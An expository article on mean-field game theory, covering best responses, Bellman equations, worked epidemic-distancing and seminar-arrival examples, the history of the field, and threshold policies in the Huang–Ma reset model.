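# Mean-field games and best response in large populations

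## Games with very many players

Mean-field game theory is the mathematical study of strategic choice in populations so large that no single member affects the whole. Typical subjects are drivers choosing routes, households deciding how much to save, and people deciding how much company to keep during an epidemic. Traffic matters greatly to each driver, but no driver has a measurable effect on it alone. The theory draws on game theory, which studies decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, and on control theory, which studies how to steer a system that changes over time. Its name comes from physics, where a "mean field" replaces the separate forces that a very large number of particles exert on one particle.

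### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A mathematical game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's best response is an action that gives them at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others', so nobody can gain by changing their action alone. Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise over their actions.

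An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, use the familiar case of two suspects interrogated separately. If both confess, each gets three years in prison; if both stay silent, each gets one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five. Confessing is better whatever the other does (no years instead of one, three instead of five), so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, even though both would serve less time if they stayed silent. Other games have several equilibria. If two people each win a prize for naming the same fruit, both saying "apples" is an equilibrium and so is both saying "bananas", because neither would gain by switching alone.

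### One decision-maker acting over time

Routes, savings and infections all unfold over time, and the standard model of a single decision-maker in such a setting is the Markov decision problem. At each step the decision-maker is in one of several states and picks one of several actions. State and action together determine a reward for that step. They also determine the transition probabilities, the chances of landing in each possible state at the next step. Earlier history has no further influence, which is what the word "Markov" signals. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state and time. The task is to find the policy π that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

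J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, r is the reward, and E denotes the average over all random outcomes. If the problem has no last step, this sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some number γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

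A small epidemic model from Guo and Laurière illustrates the parts of such a game. A person is either susceptible or infected, and at each step either keeps a distance or socialises. A susceptible person who keeps a distance stays healthy. One who socialises catches the disease with a probability proportional to the share of the population that is infected. For example, if a quarter of the population is infected and the constant of proportionality is 0.8, the risk is 0.2 per step. An infected person recovers with a constant probability. Each step spent infected carries a penalty of 1, and each step spent keeping a distance carries a smaller one, say 0.1. Given the share of infected people at every step, this is a complete Markov decision problem. Over 50 steps it has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but solving the Bellman equation backwards from the last step gives the best policy without comparing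 them one by one.

### What goes wrong with N players

The share of infected people in fact depends on how much everybody else socialises, and they are all solving the same problem. With N people the model is a dynamic game. Each player still faces a Markov decision problem once the other players' policies are known, but its state must now record the condition of every player. If each player can be in S states, there are Sᴺ joint states, and a policy must prescribe an action for every one of them. Twenty firms, each with ten possible levels of product quality, have 10²⁰ joint states. Economists who compute equilibria for such industries call this the curse of dimensionality. Such a policy is also implausible because it requires a player to observe everybody and react to each individual change.

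Two assumptions shrink the problem. Symmetry means that all players have the same transition probabilities and the same rewards. Anonymity means that a player cares how many others are in each state and take each action, and does not care which others they are. Under both assumptions the list of players carries more information than anyone needs. The empirical distribution can replace it, which for each pair of state s and action a gives the fraction of players to whom the pair applies:

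νᴺ(s, a) = (number of players in state s who take action a) / N

Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, single out the feature their method exploits, which is that the order of the players doesn't matter. Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2018), in *Mean field limit of a continuous time finite state game*, build this feature into the rules of play. Each player is in state 0 or state 1 and knows only their own state and how many of the others are in state 0. With a hundred others, a player has 202 situations to plan for. If players knew each other player's state, there would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

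With more states per player, the reduction is enormous but still not enough. The number of ways to distribute N players over S states is the binomial coefficient "N + S − 1 choose S − 1". For ten states, it grows with N as follows.

| Players | Joint states (ten states each) | Possible head-counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 55 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2,002 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 10 million |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 4.3 trillion |

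Anonymity makes the exact table grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of players, but the table is still too large to compute for a hundred players. A large population allows a further simplification. If each of N people is infected with probability one quarter, independently of the others, the infected share typically differs from 25% by about 4 percentage points when N is 100 and by less than half a point when N is 10,000. As N grows, chance averages out and the distribution of players across states follows a predictable path. Each player can then treat the distribution as a known function of time, so their policy needs to depend only on the time and their own state. With ten states and fifty time steps, a policy has 500 entries, whatever the number of players.

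The mean field is the limiting distribution of states, or of states and actions, and the population flow is its path over time. The theory replaces the N players with a representative agent, a typical member too small to affect the flow. The argument assumes that the random shocks to different players are largely independent, because a shock that hits everyone at once, such as a market crash, does not average out however many players there are. It also doesn't cover a population in which one player is far larger than the rest. Separate theorems address how closely a finite population tracks the limit.

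### A meeting that starts when enough people have come

One of the first examples in the field, due to Olivier Guéant, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, is about when a meeting starts. Swiecicki, Gobron and Ullmo (2015) analyse it as the "seminar problem" in *"Phase diagram" of a mean field game*. A laboratory has announced a seminar for time t₀, but everyone knows that it will begin only when a certain fraction of the members are seated. The actual starting time T is t₀ if this quorum is present by then, and otherwise the time at which the quorum is reached.

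Someone who arrives at time t can incur three costs. Each minute after the official time costs L, because the director is already in the room and frowns at latecomers. Each minute after the actual start costs M, for the part of the talk that the latecomer misses. Each minute of sitting and waiting before the start costs W. In a formula, where [x]₊ stands for x if x is positive and for zero otherwise:

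c(t) = L·[t − t₀]₊ + M·[t − T]₊ + W·[T − t]₊

Suppose L = 2, M = 3 and W = 1, the official time is 11:00, and the seminar actually starts at 11:10. Arriving at 11:00 has a cost of 10, all from waiting. The cost is 15 for arriving at 10:55 or 11:05, 20 at 11:10, and 45 at 11:15. The official time has the lowest cost, as it always does when L exceeds W. If people could choose exactly when they arrived, they would all arrive at 11:00 and the seminar would start on time.

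The delay arises on the walk to the room. People set out from offices at different distances, they stop to chat or go back for a pen, and hurrying is unpleasant, with a cost of v²/2 per minute at speed v. If chance disturbances are very small, the best response is simple to derive. A person at distance d who arrives after τ minutes walks at speed d/τ, for a total effort cost of d²/(2τ). Arriving slightly later reduces the effort cost at the rate v²/2 and raises the arrival cost at a rate equal to the slope of c. At the best speed these two rates are equal, so v is the square root of twice the slope. The slope is L − W between the official time and the actual start, and L + M after the start. With the numbers above, a person who will arrive after the talk has begun walks at √10, about 3.2, and one who will arrive between 11:00 and 11:10 walks at √2, about 1.4. People from offices at intermediate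 distances time their walk to arrive exactly at the start, and those nearest the room arrive exactly at the official time.

Each person's calculation depends on their colleagues only through the starting time T, so each person needs a forecast of T but doesn't need to know who is coming from where.

A person can reasonably treat that forecast as beyond their influence only in a large laboratory. The seminar starts when the last person needed for the quorum sits down. If that person dawdles, the next arrival completes the quorum instead, so one person can delay the start by no more than the gap between two arrivals. If arrivals are spread evenly over ten minutes, the gap is about a minute for ten people, which somebody might well take into account, but 0.6 seconds for a thousand.

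An equilibrium is a starting time T that results when everyone plans for it. If everyone plans for 11:10 but the quorum is complete at 11:07, their forecast was wrong. Without the random disturbances, as Swiecicki and colleagues observe, a sizeable group arrives at exactly T, and the condition that the quorum is complete at T no longer has a clear meaning. A little noise helps by spreading those arrivals out.

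### Where the theory came from

Game theorists worked with negligible players long before they spoke of mean fields. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, replaced the finite list of players with a continuum, like the points of a line segment, in which no single player has any weight. The paper extended Nash's existence theorem to such games. It also showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs (roughly, that each player's payoff depends on the others only through averages of their actions), there is an equilibrium in which no player needs to randomise. Mas-Colell (1984), in *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, restated the model in terms of distributions, replacing Schmeidler's function that assigns an action to each individual player. This formulation is much closer to that of today's mean-field games.

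These games were played once, but in 1988 Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal introduced anonymous sequential games, in which a continuum of players interacts over many periods. Each player's reward and next state depend on that player's own state and action and on the joint distribution of everyone else's. Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when the aggregate distribution evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), in *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty*, extended the theorem to populations whose aggregate distribution is uncertain because some randomness does not average out across players. Much of the conceptual core of mean-field games was thus in the economics literature by the end of the 1980s, though largely as existence theorems.

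The name and most of the current methods date from the mid-2000s, when two groups independently arrived at similar ideas. Huang, Malhamé and Caines came from control engineering and were interested in applications such as power control in wireless networks. They considered ordinary Nash strategies impractical because each agent would need to know the states and parameters of all the others. Their alternative, which they called the Nash certainty equivalence principle, was to treat the effect of the population as an outside signal, solve one agent's control problem against that signal, and then require that the agents' combined behaviour generate the same signal. An agent can carry out the resulting policy knowing only its own state and some statistics about the population, and the method allows for several classes of agents with different dynamics. Their first results covered linear dynamics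 or mild departures from them, and their 2006 paper extended the method to fully nonlinear dynamics.

Lasry and Lions approached the subject from the theory of differential equations. Lasry and Lions (2006) started from Nash equilibria among N players in long-run problems with random disturbances, derived the mean-field equations rigorously as N goes to infinity, and proved general results on when the solution is unique. Huang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, solving the infinite game first and then applying its policies to a large finite population. Lasry and Lions's survey, *Mean field games* (2007), explains the name by analogy with statistical mechanics and presents three examples from economics and finance. In continuous time the theory typically takes the form of two linked equations. One runs backwards from the final date and gives the value of each position to the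 representative agent; the other runs forwards from the initial date and describes how the population changes.

Partial differential equations are demanding, and many applications have only a few states. Gomes, Mohr and Souza studied mean-field games of this kind, and Guo and Laurière credit them with the first study, in 2010, in which both time and states are discrete. Their continuous-time game with two states uses ordinary differential equations instead of partial ones. One equation describes the fraction of players in state 0, starting from its known initial value. The others describe the expected cost to a player in each state, working backward from the known costs at the end. Gomes and colleagues proved that the game with finitely many players converges to this system as the number of players grows, and estimated how fast. They suggest switching between mobile phone companies as an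 application, and note that equations of the same type arise in an earlier model by Guéant, in which workers choose between two sectors of the labour market.

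## Best response to a fixed population

The central step in a mean-field game is to freeze the population flow and let one agent optimise against it. Suppose the flow ν gives the distribution of states and actions, νₜ, at every step t from 0 to a last step T. The representative agent then looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

J(π; ν) = E[ Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ, νₜ) ]

The probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ). The rewards and transition probabilities both depend on the flow, but the flow is now a fixed list of numbers. They therefore vary only with the time and the agent's own state and action, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision problem.

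Freezing the flow also makes the mathematics simpler. In the epidemic model, the number of new infections is proportional to the infected share multiplied by the share of people who are susceptible and go out. Both shares change as the epidemic spreads, so the population's path is non-linear. For the representative agent, the infected share is given, so the agent's probabilities of being in each state evolve linearly. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, emphasise transitions that depend on the population, as infection does here. In much of the earlier work on games with finitely many states, players affected each other only through their costs.

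### Three premises

The flow stays fixed when the agent changes policy because the agent's influence on it is negligible. Guo and Laurière give the example of households that take wages and interest rates as given. Each household's saving does move the interest rate a little, and a household that took this into account would have to work out how everyone else would react.

An agent that knows the flow can plan ahead. Today's decision depends on next week's infection risk, and the agent needs a forecast of the infected share to calculate that risk. Because the forecast is a single definite path, the agent would learn nothing new by watching the population.

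The agent must also know the model's rewards and transition probabilities. An agent who believes that going out is half as risky as it is can do every calculation correctly and still choose badly.

Economists call the last two premises together "rational expectations", meaning that the probabilities the agent uses are the true ones. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, distinguish this from rationality, which requires only that agents maximise some objective. If the flow contains no randomness, rational expectations about it amount to perfect foresight. Moll and Ryzhik observe that every mean-field game they know of in the mathematical literature assumes rational expectations, usually implicitly.

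### Solving backwards from the last step

At the last step there is no future to consider, so the agent simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward. One step earlier, the agent already knows what each state will be worth at the last step and can weigh that against the immediate reward. Repeating this back to the start gives the Bellman equation for a finite horizon:

V_T(s) = maxₐ r_T(s, a, ν_T)

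Vₜ(s) = maxₐ { rₜ(s, a, νₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′) }, for t = T − 1, …, 0

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The expression in braces is the value of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. A policy that always picks an action with the highest such value is a best response. With two states, two actions and 50 steps, the agent has to compute only 200 of these values.

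A deterministic best response always exists in this setting, but it need not be the only one. If two actions tie for best, the agent may take either or randomize between them with any probabilities. A best response may also prescribe any action in states the agent has no chance of reaching.

### The distancing model, worked by hand

Suppose that 40% of the population is infected in every period. The infection factor is still 0.8, so a susceptible agent who goes out catches the disease with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Keeping a distance now costs 0.2 per period, being infected costs 1, and the recovery probability is 0.3. Costs are easier to count here than rewards, so the value function is the lowest expected total cost.

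In the last period no agent keeps their distance, because an infection caught then has no consequences within the model. The cost is 0 for a susceptible agent and 1 for an infected one.

One step before the end, a susceptible agent who keeps a distance loses 0.2 and is certain to finish healthy. One who goes out loses nothing today but has a 0.32 chance of losing 1 tomorrow, so distancing has the lower expected loss. An infected agent goes out, since distancing doesn't speed up recovery, and expects to lose 1 today and 0.7 tomorrow.

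Two steps before the end, distancing costs 0.2 today and 0.2 tomorrow, for a total of 0.4. The expected cost of going out is 0.32 × 1.7 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same calculation applies to the earlier periods.

| Steps before the end | Susceptible, keeps a distance | Susceptible, goes out | Infected | Distance if the infected share exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | never |
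| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.70 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 2.25 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 2.70 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 3.07 | 0.119 |

The last column gives the cut-off for the infected share in the current period, assuming a share of 0.4 in later periods. Let Δ be the extra cost of starting the next period infected instead of susceptible. Going out at an infected share m has an expected cost of 0.8 × m × Δ, and the agent keeps its distance if this exceeds 0.2. One step before the end, Δ is 1 and the cut-off is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Two steps before the end, Δ is 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5 and the cut-off falls to about 0.167.

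The cut-off is lower when more periods remain because an agent infected early will probably be ill for several periods, while one infected just before the end is ill for only one. The average infection lasts 1/0.3, or about 3.3 periods. Each infected period brings a loss of 1 but avoids the loss of 0.2 that a healthy agent would incur by distancing, so over a long horizon Δ approaches 0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.67 and the cut-off approaches 0.094. If the infected share is 0.2 throughout, the agent keeps a distance until two steps before the end and then goes out, although the risk hasn't changed. This is a threshold policy, and the difference in value between the two actions is its switching function.

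The same figures can be used to calculate how much mistakes add to an agent's expected cost. A susceptible agent who goes out in both of the periods before the last has an expected cost of 0.76 instead of 0.40. The first outing adds 0.68 − 0.40 = 0.28. The second adds 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12 if the agent is still healthy, which has probability 0.68, so it adds 0.08 on average. Guo and Laurière prove that any policy's total shortfall is the sum, over all times, states and actions, of the probability of being in that state at that time and taking that action, multiplied by how far the action falls short of the best one.

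### No last period

With an infinite horizon there is no last step to work back from. If future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, and the rewards, the transition probabilities and the population's distribution all stay constant, the agent faces the same problem at every step. A single value function then satisfies the stationary Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a, ν) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, ν) V(s′) }

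V now appears on both sides of the equation. One way to find it is to put any guess into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

In the distancing model with γ = 0.9 and an infected share of 0.4, a susceptible agent always keeps a distance, at a total discounted cost of 2, compared with about 4.16 for an infected agent. If the infected share is constant, a susceptible agent keeps a distance when that share is above about 0.13. This cut-off is higher than the long-horizon figure of 0.094 because discounting gives later days of illness less weight.

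This form requires the population's distribution across states to stay constant over time. If the infected share changes, the value of being healthy depends on the date, even with an infinite horizon. Doncel and colleagues therefore let policies depend on time in their discounted games.

### Choosing how fast to switch

In continuous time an agent can't pick an action "for this step". In the two-state game that Gomes and colleagues study, the agent chooses a switching rate α instead. During a short interval of length δ, the chance of moving to the other state is about αδ. Take customers of two phone companies, 0 and 1, and let θ(t) be the known fraction of customers with company 0. Let c(i, θ, α) be the running cost for a customer of company i, and u(i, t) the lowest expected cost from time t onwards. Over the short interval,

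u(i, t) ≈ min { c(i, θ, α)δ + αδ·u(1 − i, t + δ) + (1 − αδ)·u(i, t + δ) }

where the minimum is over all rates α ≥ 0. Subtracting u(i, t + δ) from both sides, dividing by δ and letting δ shrink to zero gives the Bellman equation in continuous time:

−du(i, t)/dt = min { c(i, θ(t), α) + α·[u(1 − i, t) − u(i, t)] }

There is one such equation for each company, and the agent solves the two together, backwards from the final date.

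Gomes and colleagues work out a case in which switching at rate α costs α²/2, less a bonus g for each switch. The best rate is then u(i, t) − u(1 − i, t) + g, or zero if that is negative. If a customer expects to pay 5 by staying with the present company and 3 after moving to the other, the best rate is 2 without a bonus and 3 with a bonus of 1. At a constant rate of 2, the average wait before switching is half a unit of time. The quadratic cost makes very fast switching disproportionately expensive, so there is only one best rate.

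### Wrong forecasts and common shocks

A best response depends on the future flow as well as the current one. In the distancing model, suppose 16% of the population is infected two steps before the end. If the agent expects 22% in the next period, the cut-off is 0.164 and the agent goes out. If the agent expects 11%, the cut-off is 0.155 and the agent keeps a distance. The agent is less careful under the higher forecast because staying healthy today is worth less if tomorrow will be risky anyway.

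Moll and Ryzhik show how to formulate a game in which an agent's forecasts of the population flow can be wrong. At each date the agent makes a forecast, solves the Bellman equation backwards for it and carries out only the present part of the resulting plan. A moment later the agent observes where the population has gone, makes a new forecast and solves the problem again, so they may never carry out most of what they planned. If the forecasts are correct, the successive plans agree and the model reduces to the usual mean-field game.

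Shocks that hit everyone at once make the population flow random, so even a perfectly informed agent has no single path to treat as fixed. The current distribution helps predict what comes next, so the value function must depend on it as well as on the agent's own state. This adds only one number in the distancing model, the infected share, but an entire distribution in a model of household wealth. The resulting Bellman equation, which mathematicians call the master equation, is infinite-dimensional and has been nicknamed the "Monster equation".

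In most macroeconomic models, households care about the wealth distribution only because it determines a few prices, such as the wage and the interest rate. To predict those prices correctly, they must predict the whole distribution. Moll and Ryzhik doubt that any household solves such a problem. If households instead forecast prices directly by some simple rule, they need only a small Bellman equation in their own state and the prices. This is much more psychologically plausible, but the modeller must then explain where the rule comes from. Moll and Ryzhik propose that households revise their forecasting rule as new prices arrive.

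### When the others can react

With finitely many players, a best response is optimal against the other players' policies rather than against a fixed path. When one player deviates, the others' policies stay the same, but their actions may change.

The finite version of the phone-company game shows the difference. Gomes and colleagues' Bellman equation for it has extra terms for the chance that another player switches and changes the head-count. That chance depends on the reference player's own company, because the others include that player in their count. A customer who leaves company 0 lowers the number that everyone else sees there by one, which may cause others to leave. The extra terms couple the equations for all the possible head-counts, whereas a frozen flow leaves only two equations to solve.

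Doncel and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of best response are opposites. Players meet random opponents in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player's cost is 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector's cost is 0 and the cooperator's is 3. Against any fixed mixture of cooperators and defectors, defecting lowers a player's cost by exactly 1 per unit of time, so it is the best response to every frozen flow.

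Now let the others follow the rule "cooperate as long as everyone is cooperating, and otherwise defect". With a discount rate of 0.5, continued cooperation has a total cost of 2. A player who defects saves money at first, but the others then defect as their turns come round. In a large finite population, the first defector's total cost is at least about 2.67, so cooperating is the best response. The threat depends on the others noticing a single defection. In an infinite population, one defection leaves the distribution unchanged, so players whose rule responds to the distribution can't punish it.

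### The short-sighted "best reply"

A similar name in the literature refers to something else. Degond, Herty and Liu (2014), in *Meanfield games and model predictive control*, analyse the "best reply strategy", in which agents look only at the present cost and move in the direction that lowers it fastest. Suppose an agent at position x pays h(x) for being there, which may depend on the crowd, and u²/2 for moving at speed u. The best reply is

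u = −h′(x)

The best reply strategy can be derived as the limit of what engineers call receding-horizon or model predictive control, as the planning window shrinks to zero. Over a short window of length δ, the agent chooses u to minimise h(x + uδ) + δu²/2. For small δ, the part that depends on u is close to δ·(u·h′(x) + u²/2), which is lowest at u = −h′(x). The agent then moves, observes the new situation and plans again.

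The method doesn't require a forecast or an equation to be solved backwards. Degond and colleagues find it "a bit unrealistic" that agents should optimise over a long horizon, and suggest a short but finite window as a compromise. In *From mean field games to the best reply strategy in a stochastic framework*, Barker (2019) extends the derivation to agents subject to random disturbances, and warns against treating the result as an approximate equilibrium. The error in each window is small, but shorter windows mean more of them, and the total error doesn't vanish.

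The distancing model illustrates how much short-sightedness can raise an agent's costs. An agent who considers only the next period always uses the cut-off 0.25. If 20% of the population is permanently infected, this agent always goes out when healthy, spends about 35% of the time ill and has an average cost of 0.35 per period, whereas permanent distancing would reduce it to 0.2.

How much the two kinds of behaviour differ depends on the setting. Barker, Degond and Wolfram (2019), in *Comparing the best reply strategy and mean field games*, compare their long-run distributions when agents are drawn to a central point but dislike crowding. The cost of a position is βx² + log m(x), where β is the strength of the pull and m(x) is the density of agents, and agents' movements are subject to random disturbances of size σ. Both distributions are bell curves. With σ = 1 and β = 10, the variance is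 about 0.14 in the mean-field equilibrium and 0.075 under the best reply strategy. Barker and colleagues explain that short-sighted agents rush to the centre because they don't foresee the congestion they will cause there. That explanation fits a strong pull, but under a weak pull their formulas give the best reply strategy the larger variance. With β = 0.5, it is about 1.5, compared with 1.2 in the mean-field equilibrium. The two models agree in the limit of no noise.

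In simulations with two equally attractive regions, one wider than the other, short-sighted agents settle in both at the same density, because their long-run density at a point depends only on the cost there. Far-sighted agents are denser in the wider region because they consider how much effort it would take to leave. With enough noise, most far-sighted agents can gather in a wide, mildly attractive region while most short-sighted agents gather in a narrow, more attractive one.

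## Switching functions and threshold policies

With only two actions, a best response comes down to one number for each state and date. Let Qₜ(s, a; ν) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s at time t and behaving optimally afterwards, when the population follows the flow ν. This is the quantity in braces in the Bellman equation, written as a cost. If the two actions are "act" and "wait", the switching function is

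Dₜ(s; ν) = Qₜ(s, wait; ν) − Qₜ(s, act; ν)

The agent acts where D is positive, because waiting then has the higher expected cost, and waits where D is negative. Where D is zero, acting, waiting and any random mixture of the two are equally good. The absolute value of D is the amount that a single wrong choice adds to the agent's expected cost.

In the distancing model, "act" means keeping a distance. For a healthy agent facing a constant infected share of 0.4, D is −0.20 in the last period and 0.12, 0.28, 0.39 and 0.47 in the four periods before it, counting backwards. For an infected agent it is −0.20 at every date. The healthy agent's switching function has the form

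D = 0.8 × m × Δ − 0.2

where m is the current infected share and Δ, as before, is the extra cost of starting the next period infected. D rises with m along a straight line and can change sign only at the cut-off calculated earlier.

### Other things called switching

In the phone-company game of Gomes and colleagues, the value difference between the two states determines how fast an agent switches from one to the other, so its size matters as well as its sign. *Dual two-state mean-field games* (2014) has an example with the same quadratic cost and no bonus for switching. Players in that example leave only the state with the higher expected future cost, so all switching at a given moment goes in one direction.

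Control theorists use the term "optimal switching" for problems in which an agent pays a lump sum for each change of regime. Such problems entered the mean-field literature with *Weakly coupled mean-field game systems* (2016), where agents move continuously through space and pay to jump between modes. Liang, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Mean Field Competition of Optimal Switching*, study a race to finish a project in which those who finish earlier receive more. A competitor works at one of several effort levels. At level k they finish at random at rate uₖ and pay cₖ per unit of time, and moving to level j costs gₖⱼ. Let ρ(t) be the fraction of competitors who have already finished and R(ρ) the reward for finishing at that point. The best expected payoff Vₖ(t) at level k then satisfies two conditions:

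−Vₖ′(t) ≥ uₖ·[R(ρ(t)) − Vₖ(t)] − cₖ

Vₖ(t) ≥ Vⱼ(t) − gₖⱼ, for every other level j

At each moment, at least one of the two conditions holds with equality. If the upper one does, staying at level k is optimal, and if the lower one does, moving to level j is optimal. A competitor therefore changes level only when the other level is better by the full cost of moving. If a move costs 2 in either direction and the two values differ by 1.5, competitors stay where they are. The sign of the value difference no longer determines the policy, because the best action also depends on the competitor's current level.

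*A Mean Field Games approach for multi-lane traffic management* (2017) uses "switching function" in a different sense, for the rule that determines which lane is best for a driver. The model imposes a fixed penalty for each lane crossed, which keeps drivers from repeatedly switching back and forth.

### All or nothing, or by degrees

Some best responses jump from one extreme to the other, and some vary smoothly. The difference lies in how the control enters the Bellman equation. Suppose an agent can move to a better state at any rate α from 0 to 4, and let d be the reduction in expected future cost from being there. If moving at rate α costs 2α per unit of time, the part of the Bellman equation that contains α is

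2α − αd = α·(2 − d)

This is linear in α, so its minimum is at one end of the range. The best rate is 0 if d is below 2 and 4 if d is above 2. This is a bang-bang policy, and d − 2 is its switching function. If the cost is α²/2 instead, the marginal cost is α, so the agent raises the rate until it equals d or reaches the maximum of 4.

| Reduction in cost, d | Best rate, cost 2α | Best rate, cost α²/2 | Best rate, cost 2α + α²/20 |
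| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 4 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 4 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 3.0 | 4 | 3.0 | 4 |

The last column shows an intermediate case. A slight curvature removes the jump, but the best rate still goes from 0 to 4 as d rises from 2 to 2.4. Gomes and colleagues prove for their two-state game that if the curvature of the cost never falls below some positive level, there is exactly one best rate, and it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the value difference. The multiple grows as the curvature gets weaker.

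*Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026) has both cases in one epidemic model. Healthy people choose how much to socialise and how fast to get vaccinated. Departing from the official guideline on socialising has a quadratic cost, so they go below the guideline by an amount proportional to the extra cost of being infected. Vaccination has a linear cost, so they seek it at the highest possible rate or not at all.

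In *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security* (Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan, 2015), a computer is defended or unprotected, and infected or not. In each of these four states, the owner can ask to change the defence status (control 1) or leave it alone (control 0). The control multiplies the difference in value between being defended and being unprotected, so the optimal choice depends only on the sign of that difference. When there are no ties, only four of the sixteen possible policies can be optimal, because an owner who would drop the defence would not take it up if they lacked it.

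The formulas become simple if requests take effect almost at once and defence doesn't speed up recovery. Let a and b be the infection rates with and without defence, and q the recovery rate. Defending a healthy computer is then worthwhile if the fee per unit of time is less than (b − a)/(b + q) times the loss per unit of time from infection. With b = 0.5, a = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the fee must be below 30% of the loss.

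A choice between two separate actions is always a linear problem, even if the agent may randomise. Acting with probability p has expected cost p·Q(act) + (1 − p)·Q(wait), which is linear in p, so no mixture has a lower expected cost than the better action. A mixed policy can be a best response only where the switching function is zero, which is where the two actions tie. An equilibrium may depend on these ties. Liang and colleagues point out that their race may have no equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

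### The reset model

A switching function may change sign many times as the state varies, and the agent would then need a long list of instructions. Huang and Ma (2017), in *Mean Field Stochastic Games with Binary Action Spaces and Monotone Costs*, introduced a game in which this can't happen. Their motivating example is a laboratory with many networked computers, each with its own main user. A computer's condition deteriorates through daily use and exposure to malware. Its user can restore it by updating the security software, scanning the disk and freeing memory, which takes effort. Each user is also affected by the condition of the other machines, because people share them and malware spreads between them.

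In the reset model, each agent has a risk level x between 0 and 1. An agent who waits moves to a random level no lower than the current one. An agent who acts incurs a cost γ and starts the next period at level 0. Either way, the agent also incurs a running cost R(x, z) for the current period, where z is the average risk level in the population. R is continuous and strictly increasing in x. Earlier examples used γ for the discount factor, but here γ is the reset cost and β is the discount factor.

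Huang and Ma (2019), in *Binary Mean Field Stochastic Games*, analyse the stationary version, in which z is constant and there is no last period. Let G(x) be the expected value of v at the next risk level if an agent at x waits. The Bellman equation is

v(x) = min { R(x, z) + βG(x), R(x, z) + γ + βv(0) }

The left-hand term is the cost of waiting and the right-hand term is the cost of acting. Subtracting one from the other gives the switching function:

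D(x) = β·[G(x) − v(0)] − γ

The running cost R(x, z) cancels because a reset takes effect only in the next period, so the agent incurs the same running cost in this period whether or not it resets. D is therefore the discounted benefit of starting the next period at 0 instead of wherever the risk drifts to, minus the cost of the reset. The population average z affects D only through the value function.

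### Why the best response is a threshold

If D increases with x, it can cross zero only once, so the agent waits below the crossing point and acts above it. D depends on x only through G(x), the expected future cost after waiting, so the proof has to show that G increases.

This requires the drift to be stochastically monotone, meaning that an agent who starts from a higher level has at least as good a chance of ending up above any given level as one who starts lower. In Huang and Ma's 2017 model, an agent who waits at x moves to x + (1 − x)ξ, where ξ is a random number between 0 and 1. The distance to the worst state therefore shrinks by a random fraction each period. If ξ is 0.5, an agent at 0.2 moves to 0.6 and one at 0.6 moves to 0.8. The agent who started higher stays higher for every value of ξ below 1, so the assumption holds. The 2019 paper assumes only a strict form of stochastic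 monotonicity and some continuity conditions.

It might seem obvious that v increases with x, since more risk means a higher running cost. But v appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so its shape is not known in advance. Huang and Ma get around this with the method of repeated guesses from the previous section, known as value iteration. Their first guess is g₀ = 0, and each later one is

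gₖ₊₁(x) = min { R(x, z) + β·E[gₖ(X′) | x], R(x, z) + γ + βgₖ(0) }

Here X′ is the next risk level after waiting at x. The first round gives g₁(x) = R(x, z), since acting costs γ and brings no benefit when the future has no cost. This function increases with x.

Now suppose that gₖ increases with x. An agent with a higher x has a less favourable distribution of X′, so the expected value of gₖ(X′) is no lower. The cost of waiting therefore increases with x. The cost of acting also increases, because R(x, z) does and the other two terms are constant. The smaller of two increasing functions is increasing, so gₖ₊₁ also increases with x. By induction, every round produces an increasing function.

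As before, the rounds converge to v. A limit of increasing functions is nondecreasing but may have flat stretches. The Bellman equation rules these out because both of its terms contain R(x, z), which is strictly increasing. So v is strictly increasing, and by the strict form of stochastic monotonicity, so is G.

D is then continuous and strictly increasing. If D is negative at 0 and positive at 1, it equals zero at exactly one level x*, and the best response is to wait below x* and act at or above it.

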